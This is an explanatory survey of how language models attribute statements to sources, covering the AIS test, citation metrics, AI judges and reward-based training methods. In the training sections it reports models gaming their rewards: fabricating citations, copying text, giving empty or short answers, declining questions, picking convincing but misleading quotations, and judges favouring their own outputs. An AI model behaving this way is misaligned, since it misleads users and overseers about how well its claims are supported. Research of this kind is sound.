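Most claims in LaMDA's test were much simpler than these, so its raters probably did better than Huang and colleagues' specialists. But that simplicity also limits the result, and Thoppilan and colleagues write that their progress was confined to simple questions of fact. In one of their sample conversations, a user asked twice when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, and LaMDA correctly replied both times that he had not. Two questions later, it contradicted itself by saying that Gagarin had brought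 back moon rock. All the test conversations were in English, so the results do not show how well the method works in other languages.

LaMDA scored much lower in the stricter test by Gao and colleagues, where annotators could fully attribute only 27.1% of the sentences in its revised conversational answers. The two tests used different questions, and Gao and colleagues counted every sentence, including remarks like "I agree" that need no source. They also accepted only the evidence that LaMDA had retrieved, so a statement could fail their test even if a new search would support it. Google's raters could look for support anywhere.

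## What does it mean for a statement to be traceable to a source?

Google's raters judged LaMDA's replies by running their own searches and deciding whether the replies were factually correct. Two raters could accept the same reply because of different pages, and neither page had to be the one LaMDA linked to. A reader who wants to check a reply needs to know whether it follows from one particular source. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) published a test for this, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a month before the LaMDA paper came out. In the LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on AIS, called it "a more precise approach" than their own.

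### The "according to" test

A statement passes the test if a reader would accept it with the words "according to this source" in front of it. In the formal version, s is a sentence, t is the time at which the system produces it, and P is the source, which can be one passage or several. Then

A statement s, read as of time t, is attributable to a source P if and only if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

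Whether a source supports a sentence can depend on when the sentence is said. A page that dates George Harrison's death to November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" today, but did not in 2010.

Sentences in a conversation often depend on earlier ones. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to an "explicature", a paraphrase that has the same meaning but makes sense without the conversation. If c stands for the conversation so far and the time, and E(c, s) for the explicature, the full definition has four conditions:

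1. The system provides P along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in its context, so E(c, s) exists.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret given only the time.
4. E(c, s), read as of time t, is attributable to P.

Suppose a user has learned that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* and asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "He was 25 years old," and adds in a second sentence that no member of the Beatles had released a solo album before. Its source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943), his role as the Beatles' lead guitarist, and the release date of his debut solo album (November 1968).

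The explicature of the first sentence is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." A reader can work this out by subtracting one date from the other, so the sentence passes. The second sentence may well be true, but it fails because the source paragraph establishes that the album was Harrison's first and contains nothing about when the other Beatles released theirs.

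Half the reply is attributable if each sentence is judged separately, but the reply fails if it is judged as a whole, because one unsupported part is enough. Rashkin and colleagues rated whole outputs in their experiments, partly because two sentences that a source supports separately can mislead together, for example by putting events in the wrong order.

Their raters first saw the reply and the conversation without the source, and decided whether they could understand everything in the reply. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the reply. Hiding the source at first kept them strict, because people who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear reply. Five people rated each item. Across four datasets of conversations, summaries and descriptions of tables, any two raters gave the same verdict on attribution about 90% of the time.

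The raters agreed less with two of the researchers, who rated 50 items from each of two datasets and matched individual raters 78% and 86% of the time. In the conversational data, most of these disagreements were about names. For example, one reply named "John Mayer" as the founder of a charity, but only the surname appeared in the source's sentence about the founding. The raters accepted the reply, and the researchers did not.

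One of the four datasets was Wizard of Wikipedia, which Google also used to test LaMDA. The supplied Wikipedia sentence fully supported 92% of the replies from a model built to stay close to the source, but only 16% of the replies written by people, who often included opinions and personal experiences. A reply can also be attributable without answering the question. When asked in what era the "British invasion" in music happened, one model listed the bands involved, and raters marked the list as attributable because the page contained it.

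Rashkin and colleagues left open how to rate systems that mix entertainment with information, and whether such systems should exist if users can't tell which parts need a source. LaMDA is one such system. When it played Mount Everest and gave Hillary's age "when he first reached the top of me", a rater could replace "me" with "Mount Everest" and check whether a source supports the statement. Its remark about how long "I ferment" pickles mixes persona and fact, and has no such obvious paraphrase.

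### Citation recall and citation precision

A longer reply may contain many statements and many citations, and can go wrong by citing too little or by citing the wrong pages. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined a measure for each problem in order to audit commercial search engines that write their own answers:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements about the external world

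citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Citation recall and citation precision both use the "according to" test. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. A system that wrote ten factual sentences and gave a single good citation would have 100% precision and 10% recall.

Unlike Google, Liu and colleagues make no exception for common knowledge. Even "The Pope is Catholic" needs a citation, because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They exempt only questions to the user and statements the system makes about itself.

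A citation that supports only part of a statement counts toward precision if the statement's citations together fully support the statement and none of them does so alone. The following invented reply has four sentences and five citations, labelled A to E.

| Sentence | Contents of the cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first confirmed ascent of Everest in 1953. | A: the climbers and the year. B: Hillary's childhood | Yes | A |
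| Hillary was born in 1919 and Norgay in 1914. | C: Hillary's year of birth. D: Norgay's year of birth | Yes | C and D |
| Both men were in their thirties and climbed without bottled oxygen. | E: their ages, and the oxygen sets they used | No | None |
| Everest is more than 29,000 feet high. | No citation | No | None |

Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. C and D each cover only half of their sentence, but both count because the sentence needs both. E also covers half of its sentence, but contradicts the other half. The last sentence is true, but it lowers recall because it gives the reader no page to check. Under Google's measure of citation accuracy, this reply would be a success because it includes at least one web address.

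### Support, citation, truth and reliability

A statement can have a citation, follow from its source, be true, and have a reliable source. These properties are separate, and each example below lacks exactly one of them.

| Statement | Cited | Supported by the source | True | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everest is more than 29,000 feet high", without a link, though any good atlas confirms it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
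| The same sentence, linked to an encyclopedia entry on Hillary's childhood | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Saturn has 82 moons", linked to an astronomy institute's page from 2019 that gives this number | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia", linked to an anonymous forum post that makes the same claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The third statement is false because astronomers have since found well over a hundred more moons. AIS measures only support, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures. Citation recall measures citation and support together. Google's groundedness ratings came closer to measuring truth. Even a statement with all four properties may cite a page the model did not use to write it.

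Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, draws the line between support and truth formally. A model is "faithful" if what it writes follows from its evidence, and "factual" if, in addition, the evidence is correct. For a sentence y, let R(y) be the state of the world that y describes. Let V₀ be a function that gives 1 to every state of the world that actually obtains and 0 to every other state. V̂₀ is an estimate of V₀ from the model's evidence. Then

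- a model is faithful if V̂₀[R(y)] = 1 for every sentence y it produces;
- a model is factual if V₀[R(y)] = 1 for every sentence y it produces.

If the evidence is right about everything, the two functions are the same and a faithful model is also factual. They differ on the sentence about Saturn, which has the value 1 when judged against the 2019 page and 0 when judged against the actual number of moons. The formula for factuality is looser than the definition in words, because a model that always guessed correctly would satisfy the formula without any evidence. The definition in words is more useful to a reader who wants to check a statement.

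Bouyamourn proposes to make models faithful by discarding any output that does not paraphrase a claim in the evidence. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude "He was 25 years old", which follows from the two dates in the Harrison paragraph but does not paraphrase anything there. AIS allows such inferences, so it would accept many ordinary answers that Bouyamourn's rule would discard.

### Automatic judges

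Human rating is slow. Even with practice, Rashkin and colleagues' raters took more than a minute for each conversational reply and more than four minutes for each summary. Researchers therefore use models for much of the rating.

One kind of judge is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, use one with 11 billion parameters to calculate citation recall and precision automatically. For recall, they join all the passages that a sentence cites and have the model predict whether the sentence follows from them. For precision, they count a citation as irrelevant if it does not support the sentence on its own and the other citations support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 for precision if it is not irrelevant and its sentence is fully supported.

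On the Everest reply, a perfect entailment model would give the same results as before, 50% and 60%. The two methods differ when sources overlap. Suppose the second sentence also cited another page with Norgay's year of birth. Removing either page on Norgay would then leave the sentence supported, so the automatic rule would mark both as irrelevant, even though the sentence needs one of them. Liu and colleagues' rule would count both. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which a citation placed after one half of a sentence counts as redundant because a page cited for the other half covers both. Its remedy is to split sentences into single claims and judge each separately.

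Gao, Yen and colleagues tested their judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, and the two agreed 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because an entailment model outputs only yes or no and cannot detect partial support.

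An automatic judge's overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's answers had a citation recall of 75.3% by the judge's count and 74.7% by people's. The researchers then generated four answers to each question and kept the one the judge scored highest. Recall rose by 8.6 points to 83.9% by the judge's count, but by only 4.6 points to 79.3% by people's. Some of the gain the judge measured came from selecting answers for which it overestimated recall. This can happen whenever developers optimise a system against an automatic judge.

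The other kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reports a proposal to use such models instead of entailment models to make citation checking more accurate and flexible. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), uses them. Each test item contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. A response fails if any informative claim lacks support in the document or the request.

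The judges also reject responses that do not properly address the request, such as a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy that is just one vague sentence about its being clean but having "some challenges". This requirement prevents a model from scoring well on groundedness by changing the subject, as LaMDA could.

The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, dates from December 2025. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the test items but replaced the judges, after comparing several models' ratings with human ratings of 320 responses (252 grounded and 68 ungrounded). The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

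| Judge | Version | Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded responses rejected (of 68) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | v1 | 249 | 10 | 81% | 57 |
| GPT-4o | v1 | 223 | 20 | 76% | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | v1 | 198 | 19 | 68% | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | v2 | 210 | 33 | 76% | 65 |
| GPT-5 | v2 | 183 | 46 | 72% | 65 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that accepted every response would be right 79% of the time, more often than either of the current judges. Cheng and colleagues chose the new judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies grounded and ungrounded responses. A judge that accepted everything would score only 44 on this measure. The new judges find many more of the ungrounded responses than the old ones did, but also reject more of the grounded ones. People had accepted 69 of the 115 responses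 that GPT-5 rejected, though they may have missed errors in some of them.

The choice of judges greatly affects the scores. For these 320 responses, the three old judges would give an average score of 86% and the two new ones 70%, while people gave 79%. The top score was 83.6% when the benchmark launched and 74.2%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the December 2025 results, but that difference is not evidence that models got worse. The scores are more useful for comparing models under the same judges, and even then small differences may reflect the judges' preferences.

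Models used as judges may also favour their own outputs. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that in the benchmark's first version, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, so the benchmark averages scores from several judges. This bias is not universal. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for avoiding unsupported claims, while two other judges ranked it first. A majority vote of three judges usually helped in that study, but a single strong judge sometimes did better.

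### Kinds of support

All these measures give a yes or no for each statement, response or citation. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (April 2026), Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig argue that this hides what readers most need to know. They gave four commercial systems a report that listed an invented company's "total revenue" as $847.2 million, and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure, one quoted the phrase around it, one rounded it to "over $847 million", and one shortened "total revenue" to "revenue". The source supports all four answers, but the last assumes that the user's "revenue" means the same as the report's "total revenue".

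The problem is worse for questions that call for judgement. To answer "Is Acme doing well?", a system has to decide what doing well means, choose which sentences are evidence for it, and draw a conclusion from them, but a "supported" label doesn't show any of these steps.

Sarkar and colleagues instead propose labelling each statement with its relation to the source, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, deduction that depends on an extra assumption, or induction. The Harrison paragraph could support a statement in any of these ways.

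| Relation to the source | Statement |
|---|---|
| Quotation | The album was "released in November 1968". |
| Paraphrase | Harrison's first solo record came out in late 1968. |
| Deduction | He was 25 at the time. |
| Deduction with an extra assumption | The Beatles had not yet broken up. (This assumes that they broke up in 1970.) |
| Induction | He was probably already wealthy. (The paragraph mentions his international fame.) |

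Under AIS, raters should accept the first three statements and reject the last two, because their instructions rule out assumptions that go beyond the text. The boundary is less clear in practice. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

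A finer scale would help readers decide where to focus their checking. They can check a quotation by finding the words in the source, but for a deduction that relies on an assumption, they have to decide whether they accept the assumption. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a plain "supported" label discourages people from checking the source at all.

Finer labels would also let a benchmark distinguish a model that copies from one that draws sound conclusions, even if both have perfect citation recall. Under a yes-or-no test, copying is the safest strategy. In Rashkin and colleagues' experiments, sources fully supported 99.4% of the understandable summaries from a system that only copied sentences, compared with 87.2% for one that wrote its own.

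Sarkar and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a scale, and they point out several difficulties. Almost any inference depends on some unstated premise, so the category for extra assumptions could end up covering most answers. Many statements rest on several passages, which may conflict, and it is unclear whether to label the support from each passage separately or together. People would also have to apply the labels consistently. Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters disagreed roughly 10% of the time with only two options, and they would probably disagree more often with five.

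## How have later models been trained to support what they say with sources?

LaMDA learned to support its claims by imitating crowdworkers who researched claims, so it could also pick up their habits and mistakes. Most later systems have learned from rewards instead. A model writes several answers to the same question, a separate system scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In 2021 and 2022, the scores were predictions of which answer people would prefer. More recently, researchers have computed scores by checking claims against documents. With either kind of score, training can raise the score without making the answers more reliable.

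### WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could issue commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The browser saved each quoted passage with its page title, and the model then wrote its answer from these passages. It learned to use these commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

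Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. They saw the quoted passages beside each answer and judged whether a reliable passage or common knowledge backed each claim. Unlike LaMDA's raters, they did not have to do any research of their own. Finally, they chose the more useful answer, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

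P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. Raters were supposed to consider unsupported information first, but the reward model learned only from their final choices, so support affected the reward only by influencing which answer they chose.

The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, which imitation alone would probably not have achieved. A separate group of raters preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures measure overall preference, not the share of claims supported by sources.

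*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, March 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that read Google Search results and wrote an answer followed by one quotation. The software allowed only exact passages from the retrieved pages as quotations, so the model could not misquote. Raters saw two answers with their quotations. They judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the better one.

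The reward model learned from 33,242 such pairs to predict both the preferences and the judgements of support. Like the raters, it was given only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so it could not detect when a quotation was out of context.

GopherCite's best answers were both plausible and supported 80% of the time on short factual questions and 67% of the time on ELI5 questions. The tests were small, with 115 and 121 questions respectively. Answers from a version that only imitated well-rated examples met both criteria 36% of the time on the ELI5 questions.

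### Convincing but wrong

Nakano and colleagues warn that their method for training WebGPT encourages models to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these do not fairly represent the evidence. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

GopherCite had a similar problem. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For the original model, without this training, 21.2% of answers were truthful and informative.

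Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a model to quote a source makes such errors more likely. Few people write that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has much more text to quote for the false answer than for the true one.

A quotation can also be accurate but useless. When a user asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with the same words. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, which shows why they needed both questions.

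### Sparrow's rules and evidence

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, could hold a conversation and decide when to search. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained it with two kinds of reward model, one for preferences and one for rules (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

To provide training data for the preference model, raters chose the best of four replies. Two of the replies came with a search result, a passage of roughly 500 characters shown beside the reply. Raters also judged whether these two replies were plausible and supported, as they had for GopherCite. The preference model learned to predict the raters' choices and, as a secondary task, their judgements of support.

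The rule model estimated whether Sparrow had broken any of 23 rules, including bans on threats, stereotypes, financial advice, and claims to have feelings or a human identity. To collect data, raters tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule and then judged whether it had. LaMDA could invent a childhood without citing anything, but Sparrow's rules forbade such stories outright.

During training, the reward for each of Sparrow's replies was the sum of its preference score and its average score on the rules, with small adjustments for format and length. A well-supported reply could therefore still lose reward for breaking a rule. The separate rule score was necessary because training on preferences alone made the model break the rules more often. It also matters to philosophers who ask whether Sparrow makes assertions, because it shows what the training penalised.

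When Sparrow gave evidence with a factual reply, the reply was plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. The same base model, given instructions but not this training, reached 70% and showed evidence less often. When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The training did not reduce violations of some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support replies that broke these rules.

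Sparrow's developers also checked the accuracy of 100 conversations in which participants were not trying to make it fail. They judged about 80% of its factual replies true or mostly true.

Google reported attribution training for its first Gemini models the following year. According to *Gemini* (2023), the training was meant to stop the models from inventing facts when they have no source, keep them faithful to a source they are given, and make them admit when they cannot answer. Google compared Gemini Pro with a version without this training. The training halved the rate of inaccurate answers and raised the attribution score, measured with AIS, by half. On a set of unanswerable questions, the model acknowledged that it could not answer in 70% of cases, up from none.

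### Checking claims against documents

Rewarding a model only for including citations can encourage fake ones. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward encouraged citations, which rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. Some resembled garbled versions of real cases, such as "Bowers v. Hardy" for *Bowers v. Hardwick*, although nobody had yet checked them against a legal database.

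Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pre-training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in most of the models without post-training. A simple scoring model given only the surface features of citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This fits the idea that training rewarded the appearance of support. But as Naboulsi notes, the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite, and the experiment did not vary the reward during training.

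*DR Tulu* (2025) trains research agents, which search the web and write long reports, with a stricter reward that checks what the sources contain. A program splits a report into claims, and a judge model compares each claim with the passages it cites. The claim earns 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation earns 1 if it needs none and 0 otherwise. The reward combines these scores with a measure of citation precision. A separate term penalizes invented citations by measuring the share of citations that point to passages the agent retrieved.

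*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights support quality at 0.6 and citation structure at 0.4. If the structural term checks only whether citations exist, as in *DR Tulu*, a report full of real but irrelevant citations would still score 0.4. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* are also looser than the "according to" test, because a statement counts as fully supported if a passage supports "most" of it.

For questions that take several steps, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also rewards the agent for the steps. If someone asks where the director of a certain prize-winning film was born, the agent has to name the film and the director, cite a source for each step, and connect them to the birthplace. An agent that guesses the right town gets a smaller reward than one that shows how it found the answer. Agents trained this way did better on several search benchmarks than agents rewarded only for correct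 final answers.

### SelfCite

Another approach needs no judge. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if the model's own statement depends on the cited text. They keep the statement fixed and measure how probable the model finds it under two conditions:

reward = log P(statement | only the cited text) − log P(statement | the document without the cited text)

The first term is high if the cited text is enough to produce the statement. The second is low if the statement becomes unlikely without that text.

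For example, the source for the earlier statement that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out might have three sentences, giving in order his date of birth, his role in the Beatles and the album's release date. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the rewards might be as follows.

| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
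|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.36 | 0.01 | ln 36 = 3.58 |
| First only | 0.03 | 0.04 | ln 0.75 = −0.29 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.01 | ln 40 = 3.69 |

Citing only the date of birth earns a negative reward, because the age also depends on the release date. But citing everything earns slightly more than citing only the two sentences that matter, so the reward encourages long citations.

Chuang and colleagues excluded most candidates whose citations exceeded 384 tokens. They also padded the worse examples in the training data with random nearby sentences, so that the model could not simply learn to prefer longer citations. On one set of questions, citation precision was 82.3% with the padding, 62.9% without it, and 77.9% for the untrained model.

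Across five datasets, training and then choosing the best of ten candidate citations raised citation F1, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 79.1. Training barely changed the correctness of the answers (69.8% compared with 69.6%), which is unsurprising because the reward concerns only where a statement's support is. The method should work less well for facts the model has memorised, since they remain probable without the source.

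### Precise Information Control

In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) use a simpler kind of source, a list of short claims. They ask a model to write a text, such as a biography, from the list without adding anything. In one version of the task the text must include every claim, and in the other it may include only the relevant ones.

The training data came from pairs of texts. For example, if a text covers all six claims on a list, the researchers remove two claims and have the model write a new text from the other four. The original text is better for the full list, because the new one omits two claims, but the new text is better for the short list, because the original includes two claims that list doesn't support. For each pair, the researchers chose the version that seemed likely to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

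In the version that requires every claim, this training raised the F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 69.1% to 91.0%, though only 28% of its texts matched their lists perfectly. The model's average rating for following instructions rose slightly, from 3.75 to 3.92 out of 5. He and colleagues also tested the shortcut of pasting the list into the answer, which got a perfect score for support but only 2.01 for following instructions.

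One task used false claims, such as that Oscar Wilde was a scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. The model's F1 score on this task rose from 23.7% to 81.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model, scored 1% because it consistently refused to write the falsehoods, so a low score for support can mean that a model avoids false statements.

### Copying

If the reward is the share of sentences that the sources support, copying sentences from the sources is an easy way to raise it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express this as

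reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, s_c is the share of copied sentences that have support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. If s_a is 80% and s_c is 95%, a model that copies nothing earns 0.80 and one that copies everything earns 0.95, although its own sentences are no more reliable than before.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on this reward. They then tried adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and, separately, a penalty for copying. The table shows results on a set of ambiguous questions. "Correct answers found" is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

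| Training | Sentences with support | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three kinds of training raised the share of supported sentences but made the answers less useful. The penalty for copying led the model to decline most questions. The model also wrote more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

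Pham and colleagues propose giving credit to individual sentences during training. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds something to the question, and the sources support it. Training compares each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the method cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good overall as the original models' answers, and better than those from the other training methods.

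### Saying too little

A model can also avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A one-sentence answer is fully supported 95% of the time, but a ten-sentence answer is fully supported only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A reward that requires every sentence to have support therefore favours short answers.

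*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) counters this by adding a bonus for the number of correct claims and another for beating a reference answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead draw up a checklist, or rubric, of what a good answer to each question should cover. Their combined reward is

reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × W

G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise. C measures how much of the checklist the answer covers. Required points contribute up to 0.8, and optional points contribute up to 0.2 more once the answer covers all the required ones. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise.

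The following three invented answers show how the rewards differ. They respond to a question about the first ascent of Everest that has four required points and two optional ones.

| Answer | G | C | W | Support only | Checklist only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supported sentence that covers one required point | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Ten sentences that cover all required points and one optional point, with one sentence unsupported | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
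| The same ten sentences, all supported | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |

The first and third answers score the same under a reward for support alone, as do the second and third under a reward for coverage alone. The combined reward scores the third well above the others, but it still ranks the short answer above the full one with a single unsupported sentence, an order many readers would reverse.

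Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each of these rewards and with a version of the bonuses for detail and preference.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Coverage of the checklist | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
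| Support, checklist and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

After the first row of the table, support and coverage move in opposite directions. The combined reward improved on the untrained model in both, but lost most of the gain in support. Training also affected unrelated tasks such as creative writing, where the model's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after training for support alone and rose to 29.2% with the combined reward. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in a second model, with 8 billion parameters. Much larger models may have less trouble combining support and coverage, because they make fewer errors to begin with.

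### Declining to answer

GopherCite could reply "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. When it left 30% of the questions unanswered, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to over 90% on factual questions, and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5 questions.

Newer methods train the model to choose between answering and admitting ignorance. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an answer earns a reward of 1 if retrieved documents support all of it and 0 otherwise. This training makes answers with errors less likely and is meant to preserve both correct answers and admissions of ignorance. A penalty for drifting from the original model is meant to keep the trained model from declining questions it could have answered.

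For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. The average reward for answering equals the probability of being right, so the model does better to answer whenever that probability is above 10%. With a 20% chance of being right, it would still answer, and would be wrong four times out of five. Raising the reward for refusals to 0.5 would stop these guesses, but the model would then also decline questions it could get right 40% of the time.

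## Does a cited source show where the statement came from?

A model that has learned from its training text that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory, then find a page that supports it and link to that page. The citation would then pass the "according to" test, even though the model would have written the same sentence if the page had never existed.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which links a statement to a source that supports it, from contributive attribution, which links it to a source that helped to cause it. Any page that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres corroborates that answer, whichever model wrote it, but whether a source contributed depends on the particular model. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for a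 training document by imagining that the model is trained again without it and asked the same question. If the new model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed to the original answer, because the new answer no longer implies the old one. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the document made no difference to the content.

### Answering first and citing afterwards

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model had retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than Bouyamourn's use of "faithful", which requires only that a statement follow from the evidence. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that fits, the paper calls this post-rationalization. It can produce a good citation, such as a page that names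 Berlin as Germany's capital, or a bad one, such as a page about Berlin's nightlife that happens to contain the right word.

LaMDA wrote a draft before it searched. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore groups it with systems that answer first and find citations afterwards, and warns that their answers and sources may not match. That description is only partly right, because LaMDA's input included the search result when it rewrote the draft. In Thoppilan and colleagues' examples about Nadal and Gascoigne, the search results caused the changes. If a draft was already correct, the search could only confirm it, and a reader can't tell from the finished reply whether the search changed the draft or confirmed it.

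Most later systems retrieve evidence before writing an answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) surveys methods that use outside evidence, and 58% of them retrieve it before writing, while 18% retrieve it afterwards. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added after the answer unfaithful by design. A model that cites as it writes may cite faithfully, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

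Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and attached citations to short phrases in its answer. The researchers copied one of these phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and ran the model again. A bare phrase adds no information, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it.

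When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but this rate doesn't describe ordinary use, because the researchers altered the passages to induce wrong citations. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have kept the right citation and added the wrong one.

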